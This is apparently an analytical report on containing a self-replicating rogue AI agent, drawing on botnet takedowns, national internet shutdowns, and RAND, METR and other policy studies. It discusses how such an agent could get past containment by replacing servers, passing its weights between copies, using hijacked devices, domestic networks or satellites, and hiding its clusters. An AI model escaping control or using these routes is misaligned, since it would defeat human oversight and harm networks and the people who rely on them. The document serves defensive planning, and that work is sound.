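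Repeated short interruptions can still slow an outbreak. Suppose copies of an AI agent needed a shared server to plan their attacks, and network operators kept it offline for an average of six hours a day. The copies would spread only three-quarters of the time, so a doubling time of 2 days would rise to about 2.7 days. To raise it to 4 days, network operators would have to keep the server offline for an average of 12 hours a day. An agent that could set up its own replacement servers might recover faster than the people running Kimwolf did, because it could work without sleep.

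In December 2025 defenders twice took down domain names that led to Kimwolf's servers. On 3 February 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version with backup methods for locating the servers. Some of these methods did not depend on any ordinary domain registry. As with Conficker, the developers had studied the defenders' actions and changed the software to get around them.

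Publishing the weakness Kimwolf exploited worked somewhat better. On 2 January 2026 the security company Synthient explained how Kimwolf was reaching devices behind home routers. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the disclosure curbed Kimwolf's spread somewhat, but that several new botnets then copied its methods and competed for the same devices.

On 19 March the US Justice Department announced that it had seized domains and servers used by Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. Together the four had infected more than 3 million devices. Police in Canada and Germany acted against people suspected of running them, and more than 20 companies and organisations helped. Officials did not formally announce any arrests, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. The seizures went further than Lumen could alone, because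 a network operator can discard a server's traffic but cannot seize the server. They did not repair the TV boxes, however, and Zach Edwards of the security company Infoblox told CyberScoop that botnets keep growing because people keep buying "weird internet-connected stuff".

### A worm inside a code library

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public library of ready-made JavaScript code. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for login credentials and used them to add itself to other packages the programmer maintained. Everyone who installed those packages became a target too.

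Network operators had no practical way to stop the worm. Its traffic was encrypted and went to npm and to GitHub, the code-hosting company that owns npm. Millions of programmers use both sites every day, so blocking them would have stopped a large part of the world's software development. GitHub therefore had to contain the worm, which it did by removing more than 500 infected packages and blocking uploads with known signs of the malware.

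A second version appeared in November and affected hundreds more packages. The security company Wiz found stolen data in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories. GitHub could delete infected packages in one place, without asking any other company, which gave it far more control than any network operator had over Kimwolf. But it deleted packages only after someone had recognised them as malicious, and by then the worm could have copied the credentials it needed to spread further. GitHub responded by making long-lived credentials harder to use.

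An AI agent could use large platforms in the same way, to spread or to pass messages between copies. Containment would then depend mostly on how closely those platforms monitored their users.

### Hosting companies with new names

Transit providers can disconnect a criminal hosting company only if they recognise it. McColo came back under its own name, but a hosting company can also move its servers and addresses to another company with a different AS number, so that filters rejecting the old number no longer block them.

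In July 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company that it accused of serving ransomware gangs. In November it added Hypercore, a British company that it said Aeza had used to move its IP addresses after the first sanctions. Stark Industries, which the European Union sanctioned in May 2025, was operating under a new name and AS number within weeks.

These moves take some work, and each one leaves registration records that investigators can follow. But they also mean that someone has to keep updating the list. Whenever the list was out of date, an agent that rented servers from such a company would gain weeks.

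### Two refusals to disconnect Russia

Organisations that could act sometimes decide not to, as ICANN and RIPE NCC did when Ukraine asked them to cut off Russian networks. A few days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's national domain endings, including .ru, and to shut down the domain name system's root servers in Russia. He also asked RIPE NCC to withdraw its Russian members' internet addresses. Ukraine argued that these measures would hinder Russian propaganda and cyberattacks.

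ICANN and RIPE NCC both refused. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN existed to keep the internet working, had to stay neutral and had no authority to impose sanctions. He added that no single organisation, including ICANN, had the power to disconnect a country's domains. RIPE NCC's board also insisted on neutrality and said that wars and political disputes should not affect people's means of communication. Both organisations feared losing the trust that makes networks follow their records voluntarily. If Russian operators had expected RIPE NCC to take sides, they could have started keeping their own records of who held which address.

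In March 2022, network engineers, researchers and several politicians signed an open letter about internet sanctions against Russia. They agreed that cutting off the whole Russian population would be disproportionate, but thought that the people who run the internet should take responsibility for narrower sanctions and not leave every decision to governments. They proposed public lists of addresses and domain names belonging to military and propaganda agencies, which each network could choose to block, much as networks already use lists of spammers.

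Two large transit providers, Cogent and Lumen, did stop serving customers in Russia that month. Other networks kept the country connected.

ICANN's record on Conficker suggests that it would be more willing to act against an AI agent than against Russia. In 2009 it helped block a precise list of domain names that almost nobody else used, and no government wanted the worm to succeed. A request to block particular names or servers used by an agent would be much closer to the Conficker case, but a request to disconnect a country because it had many infected machines would be more like Ukraine's, and both organisations would probably refuse it for the same reasons.

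### What an AI agent would still need

The operations that lasted longest were against malware that could not easily replace the thing it had lost.

| Operation | What defenders cut off or took over | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | A hosting company | About four months, judging by the amount of spam |
| Srizbi, 2008 | Backup domain names | About two weeks |
| Real Host, 2009 | A hosting company | Two days |
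| Conficker, from 2009 | Up to 50,000 domain names a day | Years, for versions that could not update each other directly |
| WannaCry, 2017 | One domain name | Permanent for the original version, days until others appeared |
| Kimwolf, 2025 | Command servers, one after another | Hours |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Packages in one code library | About two months until the second version |

An AI agent would not need a command server if each copy could plan for itself, and the Toronto worm already worked without a central one. An agent might still need other outside resources.

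The most useful target would be an account with an AI company, which the company could close without any help from network operators.

Removing model downloads would be much less effective, because copies already running could send their weights directly to the next machine. If the number of copies doubled every two days, sending the 27-billion-parameter model from Palisade Research's tests would take only about 3 percent of that time, even over a home connection. These uploads would barely slow the agent, though they would make it easier to notice.

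Cutting off rented computing is more promising. A large model needs data-centre chips, and their owners can turn them off. Most owners also charge for their use, so banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges may be able to freeze the agent's money. An agent running on hijacked devices would avoid both problems, but it would usually have to use a smaller, less capable model. Pressure on hosting and payment companies could therefore weaken an agent even without stopping it.

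An agent might also use current information. The Toronto worm relied on public reports to exploit flaws newer than its model's training data. Defenders need the same information to fix their machines, so hiding it would do a lot of harm.

Mozi, a botnet of routers and video recorders with no command server, might be the best guide to what would happen to an agent that needed none of these services. Each infected device stores the malware, passes it to others and keeps a list of its neighbours. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that removed the malware from infected devices, and the botnet was widely described as dead. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports an average of 12,501 infected devices a day nearly two years later, about as many as other researchers had counted in 2019 and 2022. The devices were exploiting the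 same weaknesses as before, and nobody seemed to be controlling them.

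## National internet shutdowns as natural experiments

ICANN and RIPE NCC refused to disconnect Russia in 2022, but governments regularly disconnect their own countries. Their shutdowns show how quickly a deliberate cut-off takes effect, what it costs and how much traffic still gets through. During Egypt's shutdown, researchers could also see what happened to computers already infected with a worm.

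### How outsiders measure a shutdown

People in a disconnected country can't easily report the shutdown, so outside groups look for indirect signs. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) describes the three signals combined by IODA, an outage monitoring project at Georgia Tech. IODA checks every five minutes which prefixes networks are announcing. It also sends test packets to about 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses and records which blocks respond. The third signal is the number of addresses sending stray traffic to a large range of unused addresses, which IODA counts much as researchers did to follow Mirai.

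Cloudflare counts requests to the websites it serves and to its domain name service, so its figures reflect what people are doing online. Kentik, a network monitoring company, adds up records of traffic volume from many networks. These methods measure a country's connection to the rest of the world, but can't show whether two computers inside the country can still reach each other, which matters a lot for a self-propagating agent.

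### Egypt disconnects in 20 minutes

On 27 January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to cut their international connections. *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011) lists the four most important providers as Link Egypt, Vodafone/Raya, Telecom Egypt and Etisalat Misr. Vodafone confirmed to the press that mobile companies had received a similar order.

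In *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013) reconstructed Egypt's shutdown from public routing records. At 20:00 GMT, 2,928 Egyptian IPv4 prefixes were visible to networks abroad. A few hundred disappeared over the next two hours. Then, from 22:12, about 2,500 disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 23:30 only 176 (6 percent) were left. Cowie told the International Business Times that Telecom Egypt went first and the others followed, but Dainotti and colleagues warn that the sequence of withdrawals doesn't show who decided what, or when.

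One provider kept all 83 of its prefixes online for nearly four days, perhaps because its customers included the stock exchange and two large banks. It went offline on 31 January. The few IPv6 prefixes stayed up throughout the shutdown, probably because nobody thought of them. The cables carrying traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt also seemed to keep working.

Service came back almost as fast as it had gone. The first routes returned at 09:29 GMT on 2 February, and more than 2,500 were back within half an hour.

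Egypt could shut down its internet because a few companies handled its international traffic and the state controlled most of the physical infrastructure. A country where hundreds of networks have their own foreign connections would have to order far more operators to disconnect.

### What happened to infected computers

Many Egyptian computers were infected with Conficker, a worm that searched for new computers to infect without waiting for instructions. Dainotti and colleagues found that some of the infected computers kept sending scanning packets out of the country during the shutdown.

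Those packets were mostly harmless, because Conficker needed replies to infect a computer and none could get back without a route. Sending spam also requires replies, and according to eWeek's *Egypt Shutdown Also Knocked Spammers Offline* (2011), spam from Egypt nearly disappeared during the five-day shutdown.

Another group of infected computers belonged to a botnet that began a coordinated worldwide scan on 31 January. The Egyptian computers in this group did not take part at first, apparently because they had lost contact with their controller. They joined soon after the country reconnected.

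The shutdown is the closest thing to a field test of containing self-propagating software by cutting a country's international connections. Copies that needed instructions from abroad became inactive, while copies that could act alone kept trying to spread. Nothing suggests that the shutdown removed either kind. An AI agent that relied on a model in another country would probably behave like the botnet, and one that carried its own weights would behave more like Conficker.

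### Iran keeps its routes and drops the packets

Iran's international internet traffic passes through two gateways. The state company TIC runs one, which carries almost all of the traffic, and a research institute, IPM, runs the other. The government has disconnected the country several times, in different ways.

In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iranians lost nearly all access to the global internet from the evening of the 16th to the morning of the 21st. IODA recorded large differences in when providers disconnected. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that networks were still announcing 85 percent of the country's IPv4 prefixes on the 17th, but only 55 percent by the 21st. Some providers must therefore have been blocking traffic before, or instead of, withdrawing their routes.

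In 2022 the government imposed a narrower shutdown, switching off mobile networks at night for about two weeks, around 100 hours in total, but leaving fixed lines running. In June 2025, during a war with Israel, it cut international traffic for several days while leaving the routes almost unchanged.

The January 2026 shutdown worked in a similar way. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) describes it using Kentik's data. TIC began withdrawing its IPv6 routes at 11:42 UTC on 8 January. Total traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 and had almost stopped by 18:45, so the drop took more than two hours even with only two gateways. Meanwhile, 98 percent of the country's IPv4 address space still appeared in routing tables.

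Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) says the authorities kept the routes because they could not have let selected people and organisations back online without them. A filter at the border can make exceptions for individual addresses, which a route withdrawal can't do because it affects at least 256 addresses at once.

A second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted 87 days. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic fall to well under 1 percent of its earlier level. On 26 May, when access started to return, traffic peaked at 40 percent of the year's maximum, and nearly 92 percent of web requests came from Tehran.

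Routing tables alone did not reveal these shutdowns, and counting the addresses that responded to scans overstated how many machines were online afterward. After each restoration, Iran seemed to have 3.6 times as many internet-connected machines as before, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of them did not exist. Equipment at the gateway was sending identical replies for whole blocks of addresses, including some that no device can use. Operators trying to count an agent's surviving copies from outside could also count copies that do not exist.

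### The connections that survived

During most of its shutdowns, Iran kept its domestic National Information Network running so that banks, government offices and local websites could still function. But in January 2026 the domestic network went down as well, and IODA reports one group's view that the authorities had rushed. By the second shutdown of the year, the network was working again and provided a restricted version of Google Search.

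Some people in Iran kept access to the global internet during the shutdown. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) tracked X accounts that kept posting from the country while most of the population was offline. In April the government formalised such exemptions as "Internet Pro", which gave authorised businesses and state bodies unfiltered access, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026).

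Other connections bypassed the gateways, including about 98 percent of the observed paths to ArvanCloud, an Iranian company that delivers web content. Five of the video company SabaIdea's 15 prefixes stayed reachable because a foreign provider carried them.

Satellite links are harder for a government to control. Starlink has served users in Iran since 2022 without a telecoms licence or permission to use the radio spectrum. In November 2025 a United Nations radio board told Iran to keep looking for the terminals and urged Norway, which shares responsibility for registering Starlink, to have the service disabled in Iran. The board cannot enforce its decisions, and the service continued. Madory reports that Iran has jammed Starlink in some cities. Libya probably did something similar in 2011, when traffic from a foreign satellite provider's Libyan customers fell sharply even though the provider's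 routes stayed up.

A satellite company might well want to help contain an AI agent. Like any other access provider, it knows its customers and can switch off individual terminals. But a government that gave orders only to companies with cables would leave satellite links open.

Exemptions also help governments keep a shutdown going. Egypt allowed hardly any and reconnected after five and a half days, while Iran's shutdown, which had more exemptions, lasted 87 days. The comparison is loose because the two governments faced very different political pressures, but Madory likewise argues that making a shutdown less damaging makes it easier to continue. Against an AI agent, every exempted hospital or bank would need its own protection, because an infected machine there could still reach the outside world.

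### Afghanistan switches off its telephones too

On 29 September 2025 the Taliban government, through the telecoms regulator and the ministry, ordered Afghanistan's first nationwide shutdown. It had said that earlier regional shutdowns would prevent immorality. Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Plunged Into Blackout After Nationwide Telecom, Internet Shutdown* (2025) reports that the providers Roshan, Etisalat, Afghan Wireless and Afghan Telecom had warned customers of a suspension.

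*Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025) shows that Afghanistan's announced IPv4 space fell from 604 blocks of 256 addresses to 197 in the first 20 minutes of the shutdown, then fell further over the next hour and a half. Eight blocks were still visible at the end of the day, some through a provider in Pakistan. Kabul lost its connection about half an hour after other regions.

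The shutdown also stopped telephone calls and air travel. It lasted only 48 hours, but the United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025) describes people who could not reach a doctor or the emergency services, and aid agencies and banks that could not do their work. Officials who wanted to coordinate a response to an AI agent by phone would need to exempt calls from their own shutdown.

### What a shutdown costs

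| Shutdown | Who had to act | Time to take effect | What stayed connected | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | Four large providers and some smaller ones | 20 minutes for most routes | 6 percent of prefixes | 5.5 days | At least $90 million |
| Iran, November 2019 | Many providers | Varied between providers | Domestic network, a few international links | About 5 days at its most severe | — |
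| Afghanistan, September 2025 | At least four providers | 20 minutes for two-thirds of address blocks, about 2 hours for nearly all | 8 address blocks | 2 days | — |
| Iran, January 2026 | Two gateways | Just over 2 hours | About 3 percent of usual responses to IODA's probes | 17 to 20 days, depending on the measure | About $37 million a day |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Two gateways | Within about a day | Under 1 percent of traffic, plus the domestic network | 87 days | $10 million to $80 million a day |

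The cost figures are much weaker than the rest. The OECD calculated Egypt's by multiplying $18 million a day by five days. That figure covers lost revenue from telecoms and internet services but not losses in tourism, call centres or online shops, according to CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011).

An official of Iran's technology trade body told Iran Daily that the country's second shutdown of 2026 caused losses of $10 million to $15 million a day. A member of the Chamber of Commerce, quoted by RFE/RL, put daily direct losses at $30 million to $40 million and indirect losses as high as $80 million. Over 87 days, the lowest of these figures adds up to about $0.9 billion and the highest to about $7 billion. Factnameh could not establish how the communications ministry calculated its own estimate (*The Economic Impact of Internet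 Shutdowns in Iran*, 2026).

Researchers also struggle to separate the effect of a shutdown from that of the war or unrest around it. The Internet Society (2025) tries to do this in its cost calculator by predicting shutdowns from elections, conflicts and previous shutdowns, then estimating how the predicted shutdowns affect the economy. Its worked example puts the cost of a ten-day total shutdown in India at $83 million, or 0.03 percent of the country's ten-day output of about $279 billion on the same measure. That seems far too low for a country of 1.4 billion people with a large software industry. This is partly because the formula multiplies the loss by the share of shutdowns that are total, 35 percent here, even though the example already assumes a total shutdown.

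The daily cost of a shutdown in Egypt or Iran would be a poor guide to the cost in a richer country that runs more of its economy online.

### An AI agent on both sides of the border

Suppose an AI agent is spreading abroad with a doubling time of 2 days, and a country closes its border before any copy gets in. If 3 percent of attempts still got through, the outbreak abroad would have to grow about 33 times larger to produce the same number of successful entries. That takes log₂(33) ≈ 5 doublings, so the first infection would arrive about 10 days later. The 3 percent is only illustrative and comes from IODA's figure for Iran. Even blocking 99 percent of attempts would delay the first infection by less than two weeks.

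A shutdown would hardly slow an agent that already had a copy inside the country, unless the agent kept choosing targets at random from all over the world. Most of its attempts would then fail, and in a country with 1 percent of the vulnerable machines, its doubling time would rise from 2 days to 200. An agent that noticed these failures could switch to nearby machines, and a domestic network like Iran's would carry its packets. At the original doubling time, 1,000 copies would become 2,000 during a shutdown as long as Afghanistan's and about 6,700 during one as long as Egypt's. A single copy would need a month to reach 75,000 machines, and Iran's second shutdown in 2026 lasted about three times that long.

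To stop the agent from spreading inside the country, access providers would also have to disconnect their customers from each other. Afghanistan came closer to this by turning off mobile towers. Even then, the agent could keep running on each infected machine and spread within a home or office.

Cutting a country's international internet connections would also block software updates from abroad, unless the government exempted the servers that distribute them. Without those updates, the country could reconnect with more infected machines than it had at the start, all with the same weaknesses as before.

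### Who could order a shutdown

In the United States, the main candidate for legal authority to order a shutdown is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress expanded in 1942. Jessica Rosenworcel, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, said the president can close or take over wire communications after proclaiming "a state or threat of war", according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. For wireless, a "disaster or other national emergency" is enough. The president need not notify Congress in advance. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) adds that the act does not define war or national emergency in a way that would restrain a president.

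No president has directly applied section 706 to the internet, so nobody knows how far it reaches. A 2010 Senate report interpreted it broadly. Legal scholars have argued over whether it contains a hidden "kill switch", since Congress wrote it with telephones, telegraphs and radio stations in mind. If courts took the wording literally, the president could probably justify closing mobile networks more easily than fibre-optic cables during an outbreak of an AI agent with no foreign government behind it, although both would carry the agent's traffic.

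In 2020 Representative Anna Eshoo proposed limiting these powers through the *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*. According to her office's summary, the bill would have required a president to show an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, use the least restrictive means and inform congressional leaders within 12 hours. It did not become law, and the U.S. Code as of 9 April 2026 still gives the president the power to close wire facilities.

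A separate procedure for mobile networks, Standard Operating Procedure 303, dates from 2006. It sets out how a federal coordination centre checks an official request to shut down mobile service and passes it to the companies. It is meant to stop people from setting off bombs by phone, in a place such as a tunnel or across a whole city. The government has kept most of the text secret, which a federal appeals court allowed in 2015. The procedure gives officials a tested way to reach mobile companies quickly, but an agent spread across the country would not be confined to one tunnel or city.

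Section 132 of Britain's Communications Act 2003 lets a minister have the regulator, Ofcom, suspend or restrict a provider's right to operate if the minister reasonably believes this is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. It does not require a war or a national emergency. The government could therefore act against one badly infected network and leave the rest of the country online. For infected networks abroad, a British minister could only request action.

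## Policy studies and exercises on shutting down the internet against a rogue AI

Governments have often shut down the internet in their own countries, but nobody has tried to shut it down worldwide. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have studied whether the United States could do this to stop a rogue AI, meaning one that has escaped human control. They have also run exercises in which officials had to choose a response.

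### METR's hidden clusters

In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, about AI agents that escape human control and copy themselves across the world's computers. METR doubted that authorities could shut down such a population. Closing one cluster of computers would leave the others running, and METR thought finding the computers would probably be impractical if agents with expert hacking skills had hidden them.

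This was largely hypothetical in 2024. Since then, agents in Palisade Research's tests have broken into computers and started copies of themselves on them, and the Toronto worm has spread through a laboratory network for a week without help. AI models have also become much better at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Halstead and Righetti report that Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws in several hundred attempts, while Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos produced 181. Mythos also wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 newly published flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of Microsoft releasing its fix.

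Nobody has had to search for a hidden population of agents, so METR's main doubt remains untested. Such a search would probably be hard, since one provider's lists missed most Mirai infections even though that worm was easy to detect.

### RAND's worst case

Vermeer assumes a far more dangerous AI than the small household replicator that Zhou and Freeman expect. Vermeer's AI has spread around the world or is about to, can survive without human maintainers, and threatens the US government or humanity as a whole. Vermeer considers what the United States could do about it alone and at short notice.

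One option for countering a rogue AI is to shut down the global internet, to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Another is to set off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, which Vermeer thinks may not be viable. A third is to use specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI or delete it, which Vermeer finds more promising but highly speculative.

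Vermeer considers shutting down the internet through its routing, its domain name system and its physical connections, and notes that a government could try all three together.

### Withdrawing the largest providers' routes

If all the largest transit providers withdrew their routes at once, Vermeer expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. This plan relies on three assumptions:

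- The US government could take control of almost all these providers simultaneously, although Vermeer thinks most are based abroad.
- The providers could stop routing traffic quickly once the government controlled them.
- The AI could not build fast routes through smaller networks and private links.

Vermeer doubts the last assumption most, because a very capable AI might set up new routes through systems it controlled. Other networks could also interfere by accident, since their monitoring systems would detect such a large change and some would probably try to reverse it or filter it out.

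Vermeer probably overestimates how much traffic this would stop. Content companies exchange a lot of traffic with access providers over private links, and networks that meet at the same exchange point could still reach each other, so an agent could keep attacking nearby machines. When CenturyLink, one of the largest transit providers, failed in 2020, global traffic fell by only 3.5 percent. Losing all the large providers at once would be much worse, since traffic could not shift from one to another, but many local connections would survive.

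Vermeer writes that some 200,000 autonomous systems would also have to withdraw their routes to make the entire internet unreachable. Only a little over 70,000 are active, but this hardly affects the argument, because no government could quickly command that many networks either.

The paper also discusses BGPsec at length. In this system, each network signs the announcements it passes on. BGPsec depends on certificates from the five regional registries, so Vermeer sees it as a possible central point of control. But a certificate matters only to networks that check it, and hardly any do. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey in which only 15 percent of participants in a routing security programme had even reviewed or tested BGPsec. For now, controlling the certificates would give a government almost no power to disconnect anyone.

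### Shutting down the domain name system

The domain name system has 13 root servers at its top level. Twelve organisations run them, using nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks the root servers might be the easiest way for the US to act.

Shutting down the DNS root servers would need the cooperation of the twelve organisations that run them, which value their independence. Two of them, ICANN and RIPE NCC, refused to disconnect Russian networks in 2022, though they might treat a rogue AI differently.

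Domain names would also keep working for a while, because other servers store copies of the root servers' answers. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after about a day. Some network administrators keep their own copy of the root servers' file, so their lookups could keep working for longer.

Shutting down the domain name system would stop an AI only if the AI relied on domain names. Vermeer considers such reliance unrealistic for a capable AI, which could use numerical addresses directly, and calls the system "a solution to a human problem". Even simple worms such as Slammer and Mirai found their victims by trying random addresses, although Mirai's operators used domain names for their command servers. A shutdown would therefore hinder the people fighting an outbreak more than it would hinder an agent that attacked addresses directly.

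### Unplugging exchange points and cables

Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to take part, and private links and satellites would still carry some traffic.

A government could instead concentrate on the busiest sites. Vermeer thinks closing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic, and cites a 2016 estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all traffic passed through data centres in one county in Virginia. This estimate is hard to believe, even for 2016, because households in Europe usually stream films from servers in Europe, often inside their own provider's network.

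The share of traffic that a shutdown stops is also a poor measure of how well it contains an AI. The busiest links carry mostly video and other bulky data, whereas a small agent needs little capacity. It could send a 4-gigabyte model over a remaining connection of 1 megabit per second in about nine hours. If its infections normally doubled every two days, that delay would slow the agent's spread but not stop it. A shutdown would have to cut the agent's possible connections, including slow ones.

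### A pause without a clean-up

Vermeer emphasises that none of these shutdowns would eradicate the AI. People would have to remove it by some other means and organise that work without the internet.

Suppose a perfect shutdown stopped all spread for a week when an agent had 10,000 copies. If nobody removed any, there would still be 10,000 when the internet came back, and the outbreak would resume, delayed by a week. The benefit therefore depends on how many machines people could clean or repair during that week without online updates from manufacturers.

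The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so countries should plan a joint response in advance and, above all, prevent such a crisis. It makes a convincing case against relying on a global shutdown. It is less informative about small agents, because its pessimistic conclusions about routing and domain names assume an AI clever enough to work around their loss, and a small model on a TV box might not be. But a small agent would probably also do too little harm to justify a global shutdown.

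### Four simulated crisis meetings

In a RAND exercise, officials and analysts had to decide how to respond to a rogue AI before they knew they were facing one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

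The 50 participants included 17 current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

Participants first heard about a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

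Participants wanted very different responses depending on who had attacked. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They thought doing both at once would be very difficult.

An outbreak that doubled every two days would grow about elevenfold during a week of uncertainty. Participants therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. An internet provider's walled garden has the same advantage, since the provider needs to know that a household is infected but not who started the outbreak.

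In all four sessions, participants doubted that the United States could shut down the machines under attack on a wide scale. They wanted to turn off only the most dangerous or vulnerable systems, but did not know which those were or how to reach all the companies that ran them. Many of the machines might be imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to help. One group added that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, so officials would need another way to communicate.

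The exercise is good evidence of which decisions officials find hard, but it could not test whether a shutdown would work. RAND had written the second briefing in advance, so participants' decisions in the first half could not prevent the agents from spreading. No one took part as a network operator, and an operator might have known which requests were technically possible. The participants' doubts about a wide shutdown are therefore informed opinions about the government's readiness and do not show what networks can do.

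### Deciding when to act

In a separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment might fail if an AI had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that governments consider requiring companies to report AI incidents, and that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and practise using them.

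The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, has proposed a scale of warning levels for loss of control over AI (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026, *AI Loss of Control Risk*). Level 0 is normal operation, level 2 is isolated incidents in real use, and level 5 is a fundamental failure of control with large-scale harm. The institute had also run two exercises, which showed that policymakers knew little about what a loss of control could involve. A shared scale could help them recognise an emergency sooner. But the scale describes how badly AI systems are behaving, so a network operator would still need to know which traffic to block at each level.

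*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) comes closer to this by matching responses to the severity of an incident. It distinguishes cases where an AI deliberately resists control from accidents, such as several AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene.

| Class | Against an AI that resists control | After an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
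| 0 | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems, use AI countermeasures | Use automatic off switches and require human approval |
| 1 | Divide or shut down networks, deny the AI computing power, coordinate internationally | Order emergency shutdowns, divide national networks, limit computing power |
| 2 | Shut down power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shut down systems in several countries at once, separate infrastructure across borders |

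Dividing a network means blocking traffic between its parts while each part keeps working. After an accident, the division could be automatic and brief, like the pauses in trading on stock exchanges during a crash. Against an AI that resists control, Gruetzemacher wants senior officials to authorise each step and keep it in place until they confirm that the AI is gone.

Gruetzemacher also argues that network measures could disrupt a rogue AI without a complete global shutdown, although the AI would probably keep spreading. The earlier estimates of how partial blocking lengthens an agent's doubling time support this. A partial measure could be worthwhile even if it could not end the outbreak.

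Quarantining infected homes has no clear place in the scheme. Class 0 covers local measures up to the scale of a single data centre, while Class 1 involves serious restrictions on infrastructure. If hundreds of providers each isolated a few thousand households, most people would notice nothing, but the providers would need wide coordination. Gruetzemacher describes a "swarm" of modestly capable agents on consumer devices that would be hard to eradicate because there were so many, and warns that Class 1 measures might not reach such devices easily.

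To decide when a class of measures is justified, Gruetzemacher proposes comparing the damage from the incident with the damage from the response. It would be better to compare the damage the response prevents with the damage it causes. Suppose an agent would cause $1 billion of damage and a national shutdown would cost $500 million. The shutdown looks worthwhile if officials compare those two numbers, but if it only delayed the agent and prevented a fifth of the damage ($200 million), it would leave the country $300 million worse off.

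Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the scheme leaves out how to detect and verify an incident and how countries would coordinate. These are probably the hardest parts for a self-propagating agent.

### A survey about worms and safeguards

Halstead and Righetti tried to quantify the danger in a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, about worms that destroy data. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. That winter, 13 superforecasters but only four experts answered a second round.

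The survey described a future in which AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an "elite exploit" within three months. Such an exploit works against widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no action from the victim. Respondents assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. The table shows their median estimates for 2026.

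| | Without further AI progress | With the new AI ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage: experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

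The survey's dollar amounts are doubtful. Halstead and Righetti find the estimates without further AI progress implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. They rely more on their own risk model, which suggests that the new ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in damage from the first major worm alone, though that range is also very uncertain. The respondents' agreement that the danger would rise by a factor of about three to five is more useful than their dollar estimates.

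Respondents expected AI to reach this level around 2030 or a little later. Halstead and Righetti now think those forecasts look too cautious, because respondents gave them before Mythos appeared. They cannot rule out that a model as capable as Mythos, released openly and without safeguards, would already have reached this level.

The survey compared two ways of releasing such a model more safely. A company could keep the weights private and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or give trusted defenders four months to find and fix flaws before releasing the weights. The median respondents thought either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some expected skilled attackers to steal the weights or get around the refusals. Others thought four months was too short, or that the eventual release would undo much of the benefit.

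The survey did not cover agents that decide for themselves how to spread, or whether network operators could stop any kind of worm. Its results are a reason to be careful about releasing models, but they don't show how well containment would work.

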